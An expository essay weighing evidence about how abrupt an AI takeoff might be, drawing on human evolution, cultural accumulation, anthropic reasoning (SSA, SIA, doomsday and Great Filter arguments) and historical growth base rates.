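Christiano argues that humans rose abruptly because natural selection had mostly favoured traits other than technological ability. It favours traits that help individuals have offspring, and passing on knowledge greatly benefits the group and later generations but does much less for the individual who passes it on. Chimpanzees are therefore bad at technology largely because they were not selected for it. AI developers, by contrast, keep whatever makes their systems more useful, so Christiano expects a system at the "chimpanzee" stage to be quite useful already, and progress from there to be continuous.

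Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examines this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good memory, abstraction and social skills, and that what they conspicuously lack is cultural skill, such as language, imitation and teaching. He gives rough probabilities to three main explanations:

- Culture is of little use to an animal until its other skills are good enough (40%).
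- Culture would have been useful, but natural selection overlooked it, because language requires both a speaker and a listener, and either may cheat (45%).
- Cultural skills are complex, and had to wait for other abilities to evolve (15%).

Only the explanation that natural selection overlooked culture supports Christiano's view. The others imply that usefulness rises abruptly at some level of ability, which could also happen with AI, even if developers select carefully for usefulness. Ngo also notes that altruism evolved in many animals despite the risk of cheating, often starting among relatives, so it is puzzling that culture did not.

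Work by Lewis and Laland, which Ngo cites, shows how an abrupt rise could occur. If each person who learns a skill passes it on to one other with probability *p*, it reaches an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people, counting the first. That is ten people when *p* is 90%, twenty at 95%, and a hundred at 99%. Small improvements in memory or attention can therefore make skills last far longer, giving people much more time to add to them. The same formula gives the total effect of an improvement when the loop gain is below one.

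Developers may also miss simple and powerful ideas, much as natural selection did. Ngo's example is neural networks, which AI researchers largely dismissed after Minsky and Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. He assigns a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt under constant selection for culture, and 30% to the claim that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. If the two claims are independent, Christiano's argument, which needs both, has a 15% chance of being right. Yet Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considers the comparison speculative and only a small part of the evidence.

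The figure for developers seems too low. Christiano's argument only requires developers to keep testing whether their systems are useful, not to find every good idea early, and companies that sell AI have good reason to run those tests. A long-neglected idea could still cause a jump, but there would be no particular reason to expect that jump near human-level ability.

### Individual intelligence or accumulated knowledge

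Other critics think the comparison credits individual brains with what many generations achieved together. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) calls the difference between humans and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Humans have symbolic language and build on what earlier generations learned. An AI might be much better at this than people are, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no such culture to having one, because it would start with ours.

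Yudkowsky's comparison of the twenty-first century with the eleventh supports this view. He attributes the difference mostly to time, because discoveries had to come one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor, for example, before someone had discovered electricity. People with much the same brains therefore had vastly different powers. *How Smart Are Humans?* goes further and doubts that humans are much more intelligent than other animals. It cites "feral" children who grew up among animals and seemed no better than other animals at solving problems. But these children also lacked ordinary human care, so their difficulties reveal little about what a healthy brain can do without culture.

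Yudkowsky considers arguments for and against the idea of a one-time gain. A chimpanzee that received all of another's skills directly would probably still never understand linear algebra, so communication cannot be the whole difference between chimpanzees and humans. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have crossed, though, crossing it further may bring much smaller returns. But the printing press improved communication long after speech and writing, and the industrial revolution that followed seems to have brought larger gains than either. He is willing to believe that humans have crossed real thresholds, but he doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way over them, or that no others lie ahead.

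A 1999 chess match shows how much room for improvement there may be. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move, and won in 62 moves. The team played far better than its best individual members, but they could not copy one player's skill to the others, whereas AI systems could. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussions, which weakens the example.

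Much of the human advantage came from culture, as critics argue, and this undermines the premise that the threshold for takeoff is close to the threshold for civilization. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. A likely one is that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so a species gains enormously once it can pass learning on. AI systems never had that limitation, because developers can copy a trained model exactly and they train language models on human writing from the start. Any threshold AI still has to cross is therefore unlikely to be the one that made humans a cultural species.

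### Culture as a takeoff that has already happened

If accumulated knowledge made the difference, then a self-improving process has been running for a long time, in which people use tools and ideas to make better ones. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones, so machines that design machines would continue a familiar process. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of Intel, where engineers design chips on computers. Faster chips let those computers run better simulations and do more of the design work.

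This implies that the threshold lies far below our own ability. In a simple extension of the copying model, everyone with a skill shows it to two others, each of whom learns it with probability *p*. The skill eventually dies out if *p* is below one half, but above one half it can keep spreading, and people can go on improving it. The threshold might be at this point, and our ancestors may have passed one like it long before anyone farmed. AI would then be a new part of an old feedback loop, and nothing special need happen when it reaches human ability.

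People with essentially modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for tens of thousands of years. A feedback loop with a gain barely above one can grow that slowly, and an unstable climate may have undone much of the progress. But this explanation implies that passing the threshold produced no visible takeoff for a very long time.

The Intel example also doesn't establish that the loop is accelerating. Naam uses it to argue against runaway growth, noting that the percentage growth of Intel and Google slowed as they became larger. Vinding agrees that better software alone would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy, so the question becomes whether the whole economy can grow explosively. A civilization's loop gain can also be above one while the gain of the loop through AI research is still well below one. The earlier takeoff of culture therefore doesn't rule out a later one in AI.

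### The part that stayed fixed

The main objection to treating AI as a continuation of earlier progress is that culture never improved the brain. Yudkowsky points out that people developed farming, science and computers but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve itself in all of these ways, so he expects its growth to be sharply faster.

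Human brains have changed at least slightly. Yudkowsky cites a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, though much of this change may involve digesting milk and wheat or adapting skin colour to sunlight. Complex changes also must happen in sequence. If gene B helps only in the presence of gene A, A must become common before natural selection can favour B. Twelve thousand years is only about 480 generations, too few for even one gene with a 3% advantage to spread through half a million people.

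Culture has partly made up for this. Writing extends memory, and computers do calculations that no brain could. But people have still had to understand the results and decide what to do next, and each generation has had to learn from the beginning. Yudkowsky roughly estimates the computing power of seven billion brains at 10²⁶ operations per second, and he thinks science uses very little of it. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly larger than average, and civilization achieves less than seven billion telepathic von Neumanns would.

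If human brains have stayed fixed and held back all other progress, culture passed its own threshold long ago but has always advanced more slowly than it could have without that limit. Progress could then accelerate again as AI takes over the work that still requires human brains, with a second threshold at or somewhat before research parity. If chips, energy or experiments are just as scarce, the limit set by human brains matters much less.

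### Evidence that could reject each reading

Experiments on other species could separate the effects of culture from those of individual intelligence. Researchers could teach groups of chimpanzees or parrots a skill, measure how accurately each animal copies it, and improve the teaching until accuracy is high. If the skill then grew more elaborate from one group of learners to the next, poor copying would have been the main obstacle, and the view that human brains crossed a threshold of general intelligence would lose much of its support. If the animals copied accurately but never added anything, that would count against explaining the human advantage by culture alone. Breeding animals for cultural ability would test Christiano's claim more directly. A steady rise in culture under such selection would support him, while a long plateau followed by a jump would not.

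Signs of farming from the warm period before the last ice age would show that people could farm more than 100,000 years before civilization took hold. Humans would then be further above the minimum than the date of the first lasting farms suggests. Early toolkits that grew steadily more complex while brains stayed the same size would support the far-below answer, because they would show that skills accumulated through culture. If tools improved only when brains did, the early feedback loop would have worked through genes, and culture would have added little until recently.

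Ancient DNA could test the farming objection. If an intelligence threshold determined when farming began, several isolated populations should show strong selection on genes that affect the brain shortly before each began to farm. If they show none, climate is the better explanation. Comparing modern humans with extinct relatives such as Neanderthals would help test the chimpanzee argument. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so size alone probably wasn't what mattered. A few genetic changes with large effects on learning, shared by all living people and absent in Neanderthals, would favour an abrupt threshold in the brain. Thousands of changes with tiny effects, spread over millions of years, would make such a threshold much harder to defend.

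## Anthropic reasoning about observers near a takeoff

All the evidence from human evolution comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, and such effects may also answer the objection that our being close to a takeoff would be a coincidence. If most observers, or most of those who wonder about takeoffs, live close to one, then our doing so needs no further explanation.

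Observers might find themselves near a takeoff because takeoffs end the supply of observers, because populations peak just before them, because later civilizations simulate the period many times over, or because only people near a takeoff ask about one. Each explanation depends on rules for reasoning from one's own existence, and philosophers disagree about those rules.

### Sampling drivers in a traffic jam

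Drivers often suspect they are in the slower lane, and they are often right. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* explains why with queues. Someone who joins a fast queue and a slow queue equally often, and waits twice as long in the slow one, spends two-thirds of their waiting time there. Bostrom made the same point about traffic, advising drivers to treat what they see now as a random sample of what all drivers see.

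The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) extends this advice to observers in general. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers in your reference class. The answer can depend on which reference class you choose. Suppose that a traffic jam is equally likely to hold 100 cars or 1,000, and you can see that you are 40th from the front. If the reference class is the drivers in the jam, your chance of being 40th is 1/100 in the short jam and 1/1,000 in the long one, so the odds become ten to one in favour of the short jam. If the class is all 10,000 drivers in the district, including those who missed the jam, the chance is 1/10,000 either way, so your position is no evidence about the jam's length.

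For traffic, the wider class is clearly right, because you could easily have missed the jam and were more likely to be caught in a long one. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) makes the same correction for existence, by giving more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. The long jam then starts with ten times the weight, which exactly cancels the shift towards the short one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that with SIA the choice of reference class no longer matters much, because widening the class adds as much weight through the extra members as it removes by making your own observations a smaller part of the whole. But drivers who miss a jam still exist, and it isn't obvious that we should also reason as if we might have been people who never exist.

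### If a takeoff ends the supply of observers

The doomsday argument applies SSA to birth rank, your position in the order of everyone who is ever born. An example with round numbers compares two hypotheses. On hypothesis N, a takeoff is near and leaves no observers, so only 120 billion humans ever live, nearly all of them already born. On hypothesis F, there is no takeoff and 12 trillion humans live. In this example, N has a prior probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

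If all humans form the reference class, the chance of having your particular birth rank is one in 120 billion on N and one in 12 trillion on F. Your rank is therefore 100 times as likely on N, so the odds become 100 to 19 in favor of N, and its probability rises from 5% to about 84%. SIA first divides the odds by 100, because N contains a hundredth as many people. The evidence from birth rank then multiplies them by 100, so the probability of N stays at 5%.

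We can sensibly treat ourselves as samples from a population spread over time. The philosopher John Leslie, quoted in Pereira (2017), *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, supports this with an example that answers the objection that nobody alive today could have been a person of the far future, since those people don't exist yet. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If every recipient bet on the earlier century, three would win and five thousand would lose. The example doesn't settle the doomsday argument, because Leslie fixes the size of both groups in advance, whereas N and F differ in the number of future people.

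Even if one accepts SSA, the 84% is poor evidence for a takeoff in particular, because a low birth rank favours anything that keeps the total number of people small. Suppose that a war or an asteroid that soon kills everyone also has a prior probability of 5%, leaving 90% for F. The takeoff and the other catastrophe then each rise to about 46%, while F falls to 8%. SSA makes an early end more likely but doesn't change the relative odds of its possible causes.

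A takeoff that people survive and go on to have trillions of descendants after gets no boost, so this version of the answer fails if takeoffs usually leave their makers alive and numerous.

### Adding the minds that a takeoff creates

Hypothesis N also assumes that a takeoff creates no observers to replace the ones it removes. If it instead leads to 12 quadrillion digital minds that belong to the reference class, there are a thousand times as many observers under N as under F, and the chance of being among the first 120 billion is a thousand times lower. Under SSA, the probability of N then falls from 5% to about one in 19,000. Under SIA, it stays at 5%, as before. If the digital minds are not conscious, and therefore not observers, SSA again gives 84%.

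Pereira uses this reversal to argue against future superintelligence. Animals vastly outnumber people, which already seems to make a human a very atypical observer. He therefore weights observers by how much consciousness they have instead of counting them equally. Similarly, he remarks, water is more typical of the earth's surface than land, although there are more countries than oceans. He then argues that if we create one AI as far beyond us as Chalmers's AI++, there will be many, and they will account for most of the consciousness there ever is. But if our own experience is a fairly typical sample of consciousness, such AIs probably don't account for most of it. He concludes that we probably won't create one.

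Pereira considers two ways to escape this conclusion. The first is that future computers might mostly run simulations full of minds like ours. He replies that a computer cannot simulate even the room it sits in at full speed, because the room contains the computer, so simulated worlds will tend to be smaller or less detailed than the real one. The second is that digital computers might be unable to have conscious experience, as the philosopher John Searle argued. Pereira doubts this, since single neurons understand nothing either, and adds that someone could still build a conscious machine along biological lines. He accepts that his argument does not show what would prevent superintelligence. People might destroy themselves first, or it might be too hard to build.

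The weighting is the doubtful step. Pereira adopts it because it can make humans typical, and he admits that nobody knows whether human consciousness outweighs that of all other animals. He suggests a measure from integrated information theory, which assigns a quantity of consciousness to physical systems. If a credible measure gave most of the total to mice or insects, humans would already be atypical and his argument would lose its premise.

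Pereira's argument makes living just before a takeoff a bigger coincidence. If takeoffs create most of the observers who ever exist, someone alive at that point is extremely early.

### Crowded centuries

People might also find themselves near a takeoff because more people produce more inventions, so a takeoff might tend to come when the population is close to its peak. A little over eight billion people are alive today, about 7% of the 120 billion ever born. A lifetime of seventy years is only 0.035% of the roughly 200,000 years that modern humans have existed. If a takeoff comes in our lifetime and few people are born after it, being alive to see it is about 190 times less surprising when we count people than when we count years.

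That removes much of the coincidence, though 7% is still fairly low. The 7% figure also depends on the birth rate after the takeoff. If about 130 million people a year were born for another 10,000 years, they would add 1.3 trillion to the total, and the share of all people who ever live that is alive at the takeoff would fall to about 0.6%.

Ordinary population statistics could therefore undermine this version without any progress in philosophy. A long population plateau after a takeoff would show that most people do not live near one. If the population instead peaked this century and then shrank for reasons unrelated to AI, people would be just as concentrated in our time without a takeoff.

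### Why the threshold's level hardly matters here

Counting observers can help explain the coincidence in time, but it affects the coincidence in level only if the number of observers depends on where the threshold is. Take the earlier example of a threshold ten orders of magnitude above human level, which machines reach 66 years after they match the brain's computing power. At 130 million births a year, the delay adds about 8.6 billion people to the 120 billion, or 7%. If the takeoff then ends the supply of observers, SSA multiplies the odds of a threshold just above human level, relative to this higher one, by only 1.07, which raises a probability of 5% to 5.3%.

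Observer selection could matter more for thresholds far below human ability. Suppose each of ten generations of early computers had an even chance of causing a takeoff that killed everyone. Only about one planet in a thousand would still have people, and they would all see a record of ten harmless generations. If the reference class is the survivors, they cannot infer from this record how high the risk was under SSA, but they can under SIA, because lower risks leave more survivors. Yudkowsky's estimate from Laplace's rule, which treats past failures to explode as evidence about the next attempt, may therefore be too low for someone who accepts SSA and expects takeoffs to be deadly. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar correction for disasters that would have wiped out humanity.

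### Simulations of the run-up

Later civilizations might also create observers who believe they live near a takeoff. In his simulation argument, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before reaching technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He emphasizes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the argument does not show which of them are true.

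Simulations would explain our place in history only if the simulators also preferred the years before a takeoff. If they created a trillion simulated people in that period and none in any other, about 90% of all humans, real and simulated, would live near a takeoff, including the eight billion real people alive now.

*Our Reality*, an online post, suggests that an AI expecting to meet rivals from other planets might simulate the origins of many such AIs to learn what they are likely to want, which would help it decide how heavily to arm itself and what to trade. These simulations would need a detailed model of the people who build the first superintelligence, while a rough summary might do for a medieval village. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) classify the kinds of simulation we might be in and rate simulations of the first artificial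 general intelligence's origin among the likelier kinds. They think alien civilizations are more likely than our own descendants to run them. A commenter on the post *Are we so good to simulate* guesses, with very little confidence, that perhaps half of all simulations for science or trade would match our rough position.

For this explanation to work, there must be a reason to simulate worlds like ours, and such worlds must make up a large share of all simulations of intelligent beings. A superintelligence might prefer to simulate worlds with no history, worlds in which it appears as a god, or minds in permanent bliss. If those simulations are far more common, most simulated observers will not find a consistent past running back to the Big Bang, as we do. A world that nobody simulates has such a past anyway, so finding one is some evidence that we are not in a simulation. The philosopher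 Wolfgang Schwarz reasons similarly in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* He considers simulations less probable to begin with and his evidence more likely outside one, so he is moderately confident that he is not in one.

It is also hard to guess what a superintelligence would find worth its computing power. The gap in complexity between it and us doesn't rule out an interest in simulating us, even if replaying the commutes of eight billion people sounds like a waste. Biologists would love to simulate the origin of life, although the first cells were far simpler than humans.

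A proof that computation cannot produce experience would refute the simulation version. If several centuries passed with highly capable AI and no takeoff, there would be nothing for it to explain, because we would not have been living in the run-up to one. Even if it is true, it presupposes that a takeoff or something like it has already happened somewhere and produced the simulators. It also doesn't explain why the takeoff threshold is where it is, because the simulators would presumably copy the threshold from the worlds they wanted to understand.

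### Who asks the question

Hardly anyone wondered whether they were living near a takeoff before there were computers. Suppose one in a thousand people alive today has asked the question, and one in a billion of the 112 billion people who came before. That makes eight million people today and 112 in all of earlier history. If the reference class is everyone who has asked so far, finding yourself in the present is unsurprising.

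People ask the question because they believe a takeoff may be near, and they can believe this whether or not one is. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. If the real one is a thousand years away, people impressed by computers would still have asked the same question when they did. That people ask is therefore about as likely on F as on N, so it doesn't support N. It can only reassure someone who already accepts N for other reasons.

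Some people find it strange not only that they live at this time but also that they work at an AI company, or know people who do. They take this as a hint that they are in a simulation built around such people. A simpler explanation is that the same curiosity draws people both to AI and to puzzles about their own existence, so those who come across this puzzle are already a selected group. Most of the world's eight billion people have no special connection with AI and no unusual influence over it. A survey could refute this explanation by finding that people with no interest in AI or philosophy are just as likely to work at AI companies and to worry about this coincidence.

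### What selection hides in the record of evolution

Selection effects also limit what we can learn from human evolution about how hard it is to reach our level of ability. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, every species that studies its own past finds that evolution produced it. Under SSA, with intelligent species as the reference class, the mere fact that we evolved therefore favours neither possibility. Under SIA, it favours easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that many people will object to drawing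 such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

The details matter more under SSA. Observer selection guarantees that whatever observers need evolved at least once among their ancestors, but it guarantees nothing about traits they could do without, such as echolocation. If it is initially equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

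The same reasoning applies to intelligence outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Evolution has evidently produced this level of ability several times. Slides by Shulman list three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence also evolves fairly easily, the hard step was the last one from crows or chimpanzees to humans, or the wormlike ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on.

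The absence of a second human-level species on Earth is weak evidence that the last step to human-level ability was hard, because humans have driven the other hominids to extinction and occupy the niche that such a species would need.

The timing of evolution is more informative. A step is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps in time, the share that finish within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is *f*ⁿ. Earth took about 4.4 billion of an estimated 5.5 billion years, or 80%. With three hard steps, 51% of successful planets would finish that early. With seven, the share is 21%, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson, and with twenty, about 1%. So there were probably few hard steps, too few for a long run of lucky accidents to explain how we got here.

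Hard steps also end up about evenly spaced, however hard each one is. Yudkowsky imagines lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour one, because anyone who spent a typical time on either has failed. If evolution had seven hard steps, there is a less than 1% chance that a given step took no longer than the time since humans and chimpanzees separated, and about a 6% chance that it took no longer than the fifty million years since our mouse-like ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky concludes that the evolution of humans from those mouse-like ancestors was about as easy as it looks.

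This counts against one way human ability could be special. If our ancestors had needed enormous luck to get from chimpanzee level to ours, machines might meet a barrier there that isn't visible in our own history. However, the model assumes that each step has a constant chance of happening and that no catastrophe undoes it. And steps that are hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, as Yudkowsky's example of the wheel shows.

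Yudkowsky draws a tentative prediction about AI from this. A barrier hidden by selection would probably lie below the level of mice, so many self-improving systems would all get stuck at the same primitive stage. Whoever got one past that stage might find the rest of the way easy. He has little confidence in this prediction and concludes that we can't learn anything very detailed about an intelligence explosion from anthropic arguments. Nothing in AI's progress since 2013 looks like such a shared stall.

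### The absence of visible alien takeoffs

If takeoffs were common and the resulting AI spread through space, we might expect to see signs of it, but nobody has seen any. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an online essay, infers that unless we are unique, something will stop our growth within another five to seven orders of magnitude.

We may well be unique, though. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* reports that Sandberg and colleagues found over 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins. Brandon Carter gave another reason to think intelligence is rare. The average time it takes to evolve could be far shorter than a planet's lifespan, far longer, or about the same. If it were far shorter, we would expect to have evolved earlier, and if it were about the same, that would be an unlikely coincidence, so Carter concluded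 that it is far longer. Like Walsh, he treats a near match between two unrelated quantities as suspicious.

Selection effects also partly explain why we see no alien civilizations. As Shulman and Bostrom note, an expanding civilization might have colonized the earth before humans could evolve, and then nobody would be here to see it. The faster a civilization expands, the less time observers have to notice it coming. If machines set out from a million light years away at 99% of the speed of light, they arrive only about 10,000 years after the light from their departure. At half the speed of light, they arrive a million years after it. Seeing no expanding civilizations is therefore better evidence against slow expansion than against fast expansion.

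The Great Filter is the set of barriers that keep dead matter from turning into visible colonies. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, uses SIA to argue that much of the filter lies ahead of us. Suppose that only one planet in a million ever sends out colonists. If the barrier comes before intelligence, only one planet in the million has people like us, but if it comes after, all of them do. SIA therefore multiplies the odds on a late barrier by a million, which raises a prior probability of 1% to 99.99%. Hanson discusses the argument in *Beware future filters* and calculates that if even a tenth of the filter lies ahead, measured on a logarithmic scale, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonization. He had adopted SIA in the 1990s because it blocks the doomsday argument, but it also supports this different argument for doom.

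Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), applies SSA, SIA and a third principle to the same model. SIA and the third principle reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA gives different results for some settings of the model. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, she writes that all three basically imply that the steps still ahead are harder than we would otherwise think.

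AI is a poor candidate for the late barrier. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread across the galaxy would be as easy to see as the makers' own colonies, so it would not explain why we see no other civilizations. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Grace also concludes that SIA and the filter together should lower our confidence in AI capable of interstellar travel. On this reasoning, the silence is evidence against takeoffs that lead to expansion, but it is compatible with takeoffs that stall or produce an AI that does not spread.

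Using the filter this way faces two serious objections. *SIA won't doom you* points out that the argument ignores time, although we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If civilizations became possible only recently, few would have had time to reach us, so an empty sky would be weak evidence of their fate. The second objection comes from SIA itself. If simulated people with our experiences could vastly outnumber real ones, SIA makes it almost certain that we are simulated, even if we start out doubting it. The sky we see would then be part of the simulation, and its emptiness would be no evidence about the galaxy outside.

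Astronomical discoveries could still change where the filter seems to lie. Life that had started independently on a second planet would suggest that the early steps are easy and that more of the filter comes later. Signs of a single alien expansion would show that at least one civilization had got past every barrier.

### Why no experiment can choose between SSA and SIA

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. The probability that the coin landed heads is then 100/101 under SSA and one half under SIA.

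Repeating the toss many times would not show which principle is right, because the two principles agree about a long series of tosses even though they disagree about a single one. After many tosses, heads will have come up for about half of the people who occupied the first ten rooms. SSA also predicts one half in this case, because its reference class now includes the people from all the tosses.

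Human history is a single toss, as far as anyone knows. If astronomers discovered many civilizations like ours and found that one in twenty ended in a takeoff at our stage, while the rest grew to populations of trillions, SSA would give N a probability of 5%, as SIA does. The discovery would settle what probability to give N, but not which principle had been right beforehand.

For now, people have to choose between SIA and SSA by asking which consequences they can accept. SIA turns any positive prior probability that the world contains infinitely many observers like us into certainty. Under SSA, the probability of a takeoff depends on whether digital minds belong in the reference class, which no measurement of AI can determine. Someone who averaged the two results would give N about 45% if a takeoff left no minds behind and about 2.5% if it left 12 quadrillion, even though the evidence about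 AI research is the same in both cases.

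## Historical base rates and the claim that this era is unusual

A simpler answer is that the coincidence in time is real. On this view, people now alive live in an unusual era, and a takeoff in their lifetime would be one more unusual thing about it. We have some historical evidence for this, because we can date past growth, births and inventions at least roughly.

### One lifetime in 300,000 years

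In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2024) argues that people should assume their own time is not especially important. He takes modern humans to be about 250,000 years old, assumes they will last another 50,000, and asks how likely it is that a 100-year lifetime overlaps with the most important period in that span. He puts the chance at ".33%", but Alexander points out in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that 100 years in 300,000 is 0.033%. The corrected figure makes deBoer's case look ten times stronger. DeBoer adds that people naturally overrate the period they live in. He accepts that a time could be special but wants extraordinary evidence for it.

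The calculation assumes that the decisive event is equally likely to fall in any year. Alexander accepts this for asteroid strikes, which happen at the same rate whatever people do, but not for events that people cause. As a check, he considers when humanity came closest to destroying itself, which he dates to 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. DeBoer's method gives about a 0.014% chance that this would fall within the last 41 of 300,000 years. But the date is not very surprising, because nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945.

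### Counting people instead of years

If every person is equally likely to bring about the decisive event, centuries with more people should count for more. DeBoer mentions that about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, but births are a better measure for a whole century. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 107.9 billion people had been born by 1950 and 117 billion by 2022, and projects 120.8 billion by 2050. The century from 1950 to 2050 therefore contains 12.9 billion births, or 10.7% of all births up to 2050, which is about 320 times deBoer's corrected figure.

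No demographic data exist for more than 99% of human history, so PRB has to assume population sizes and birth rates. But even if twice as many people were born before 1 CE as the 55 billion PRB estimates, the century's share would still be 7.4%.

Counting births may understate how much human activity is recent, because life expectancy was only about ten years for most of history, and many people died too young to invent anything. Dividing the births in each period by the birth rate gives the total number of years people lived in that period. On PRB's figures, about a quarter of all the years humans will have lived by 2050 fall between 1950 and 2050.

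These shares leave out everyone born after 2050, whereas deBoer's span includes 50,000 more years. If births continued at about today's rate, those years would cut the century's share to 0.2%, which is six times deBoer's figure but still small. Alexander says that if the apocalypse came tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have lived to see it, so being among them would be about as surprising as being born in North America. But he recognises that this isn't the probability that it will come in our lifetime, since it could be millions of years away. He tentatively suggests 7% for that too, but says he doesn't know how to calculate it.

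### Counting progress

Alexander thinks the best measure for a singularity is technological and economic progress. World output rose from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during deBoer's life, so two-thirds of all absolute growth has happened since he was born. But in absolute terms, a tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 would count as a bigger advance than the invention of farming, if farming raised it from 10 to 100. Alexander therefore prefers logarithmic growth, which counts equal percentage gains equally, and estimates that about 20% of it happened in deBoer's lifetime. Using total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, he gets about 15%. He settles on 15% as the chance that the greatest advance so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime.

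He then estimates the chance of a singularity, which he defines, following Hanson, as a change in economic growth as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because there have been two such changes, he doubles the 15% and estimates a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

The 20% depends heavily on the starting date. Output tripled in deBoer's lifetime, but a tripling is a fifth of all logarithmic growth only if output has grown 243-fold overall. PRB estimates that the world had five million people in 8000 BCE. If each produced the equivalent of $500 a year, output has grown 48,000-fold since then, and the share falls to about 10%. The doubling also assumes that the next lifetime will bring as much progress as the last. Finally, two revolutions are very little evidence for estimating a rate. About three lifetimes have passed since the Industrial Revolution. The chance of going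 that long without another revolution is 34% at a rate of 30% per lifetime and 73% at a rate of 10%, so the record fits a much lower rate at least as well.

DeBoer replies in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that by this reasoning people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. They arguably did, and those in the 1810s were living through one of Alexander's two revolutions. DeBoer's better argument, which draws on the economist Robert Gordon, is that progress has already slowed. Between 1910 and 1960 most American homes acquired plumbing, electricity, a refrigerator and a car, but over the next 50 years they mostly got better versions of the same things. Alexander's productivity figure already reflects this slowdown, but if progress slows further, 30% is too high.

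### What evidence can do to a low prior

Alexander calls prior probabilities "easy-come, easy-go". The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from the window should be almost certain of having been born there.

Evidence about AI is less decisive than that, so the starting probability matters. Suppose the evidence is a hundred times as likely if the decisive event falls in this century as if it doesn't. It would then raise deBoer's 0.033% to about 3%, and the 10.7% based on births to 92%. If the evidence is only three times as likely, the results are 0.1% and 26%. DeBoer and Alexander therefore disagree about both the base rate and the strength of the evidence, and settling the base rate would not settle how strong the evidence is.

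### Growth that cannot last

Current economic growth gives a reason to think this era is unusual that doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. Hanson (2009) argues in *Limits to growth* that the economy can't keep growing at current rates for another ten thousand years. According to his numbers, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, the world economy doubles roughly every fifteen years. Over ten thousand years, that would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰, while our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

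Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, gets a similar result from slower growth. At 2% a year, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Leaving the galaxy in that time would require travelling faster than light, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports that some readers objected that people can create more value without using more matter. Hanson considers one version of this objection, in which virtual reality keeps raising living standards, and doubts that it could raise them enough. The exact limit makes little difference, because even if the economy could create a billion times more value per atom than Karnofsky's limit allows, 2% annual growth would use up that extra room in about 1,050 years.

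Karnofsky concludes that this is probably one of the 80 or so centuries with the fastest economic growth there will ever be. If civilization lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the economy will grow this fast in fewer than one century in a hundred. The exception is a future in which the economy repeatedly collapses and recovers, since each recovery could bring another few centuries of rapid growth.

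Faster growth would reach the limits sooner. An economy could double every year for about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years. Hanson's speculation that the economy might soon double every few days is therefore consistent with his prediction that growth will end, though Econlib (2009) described the combination as strange.

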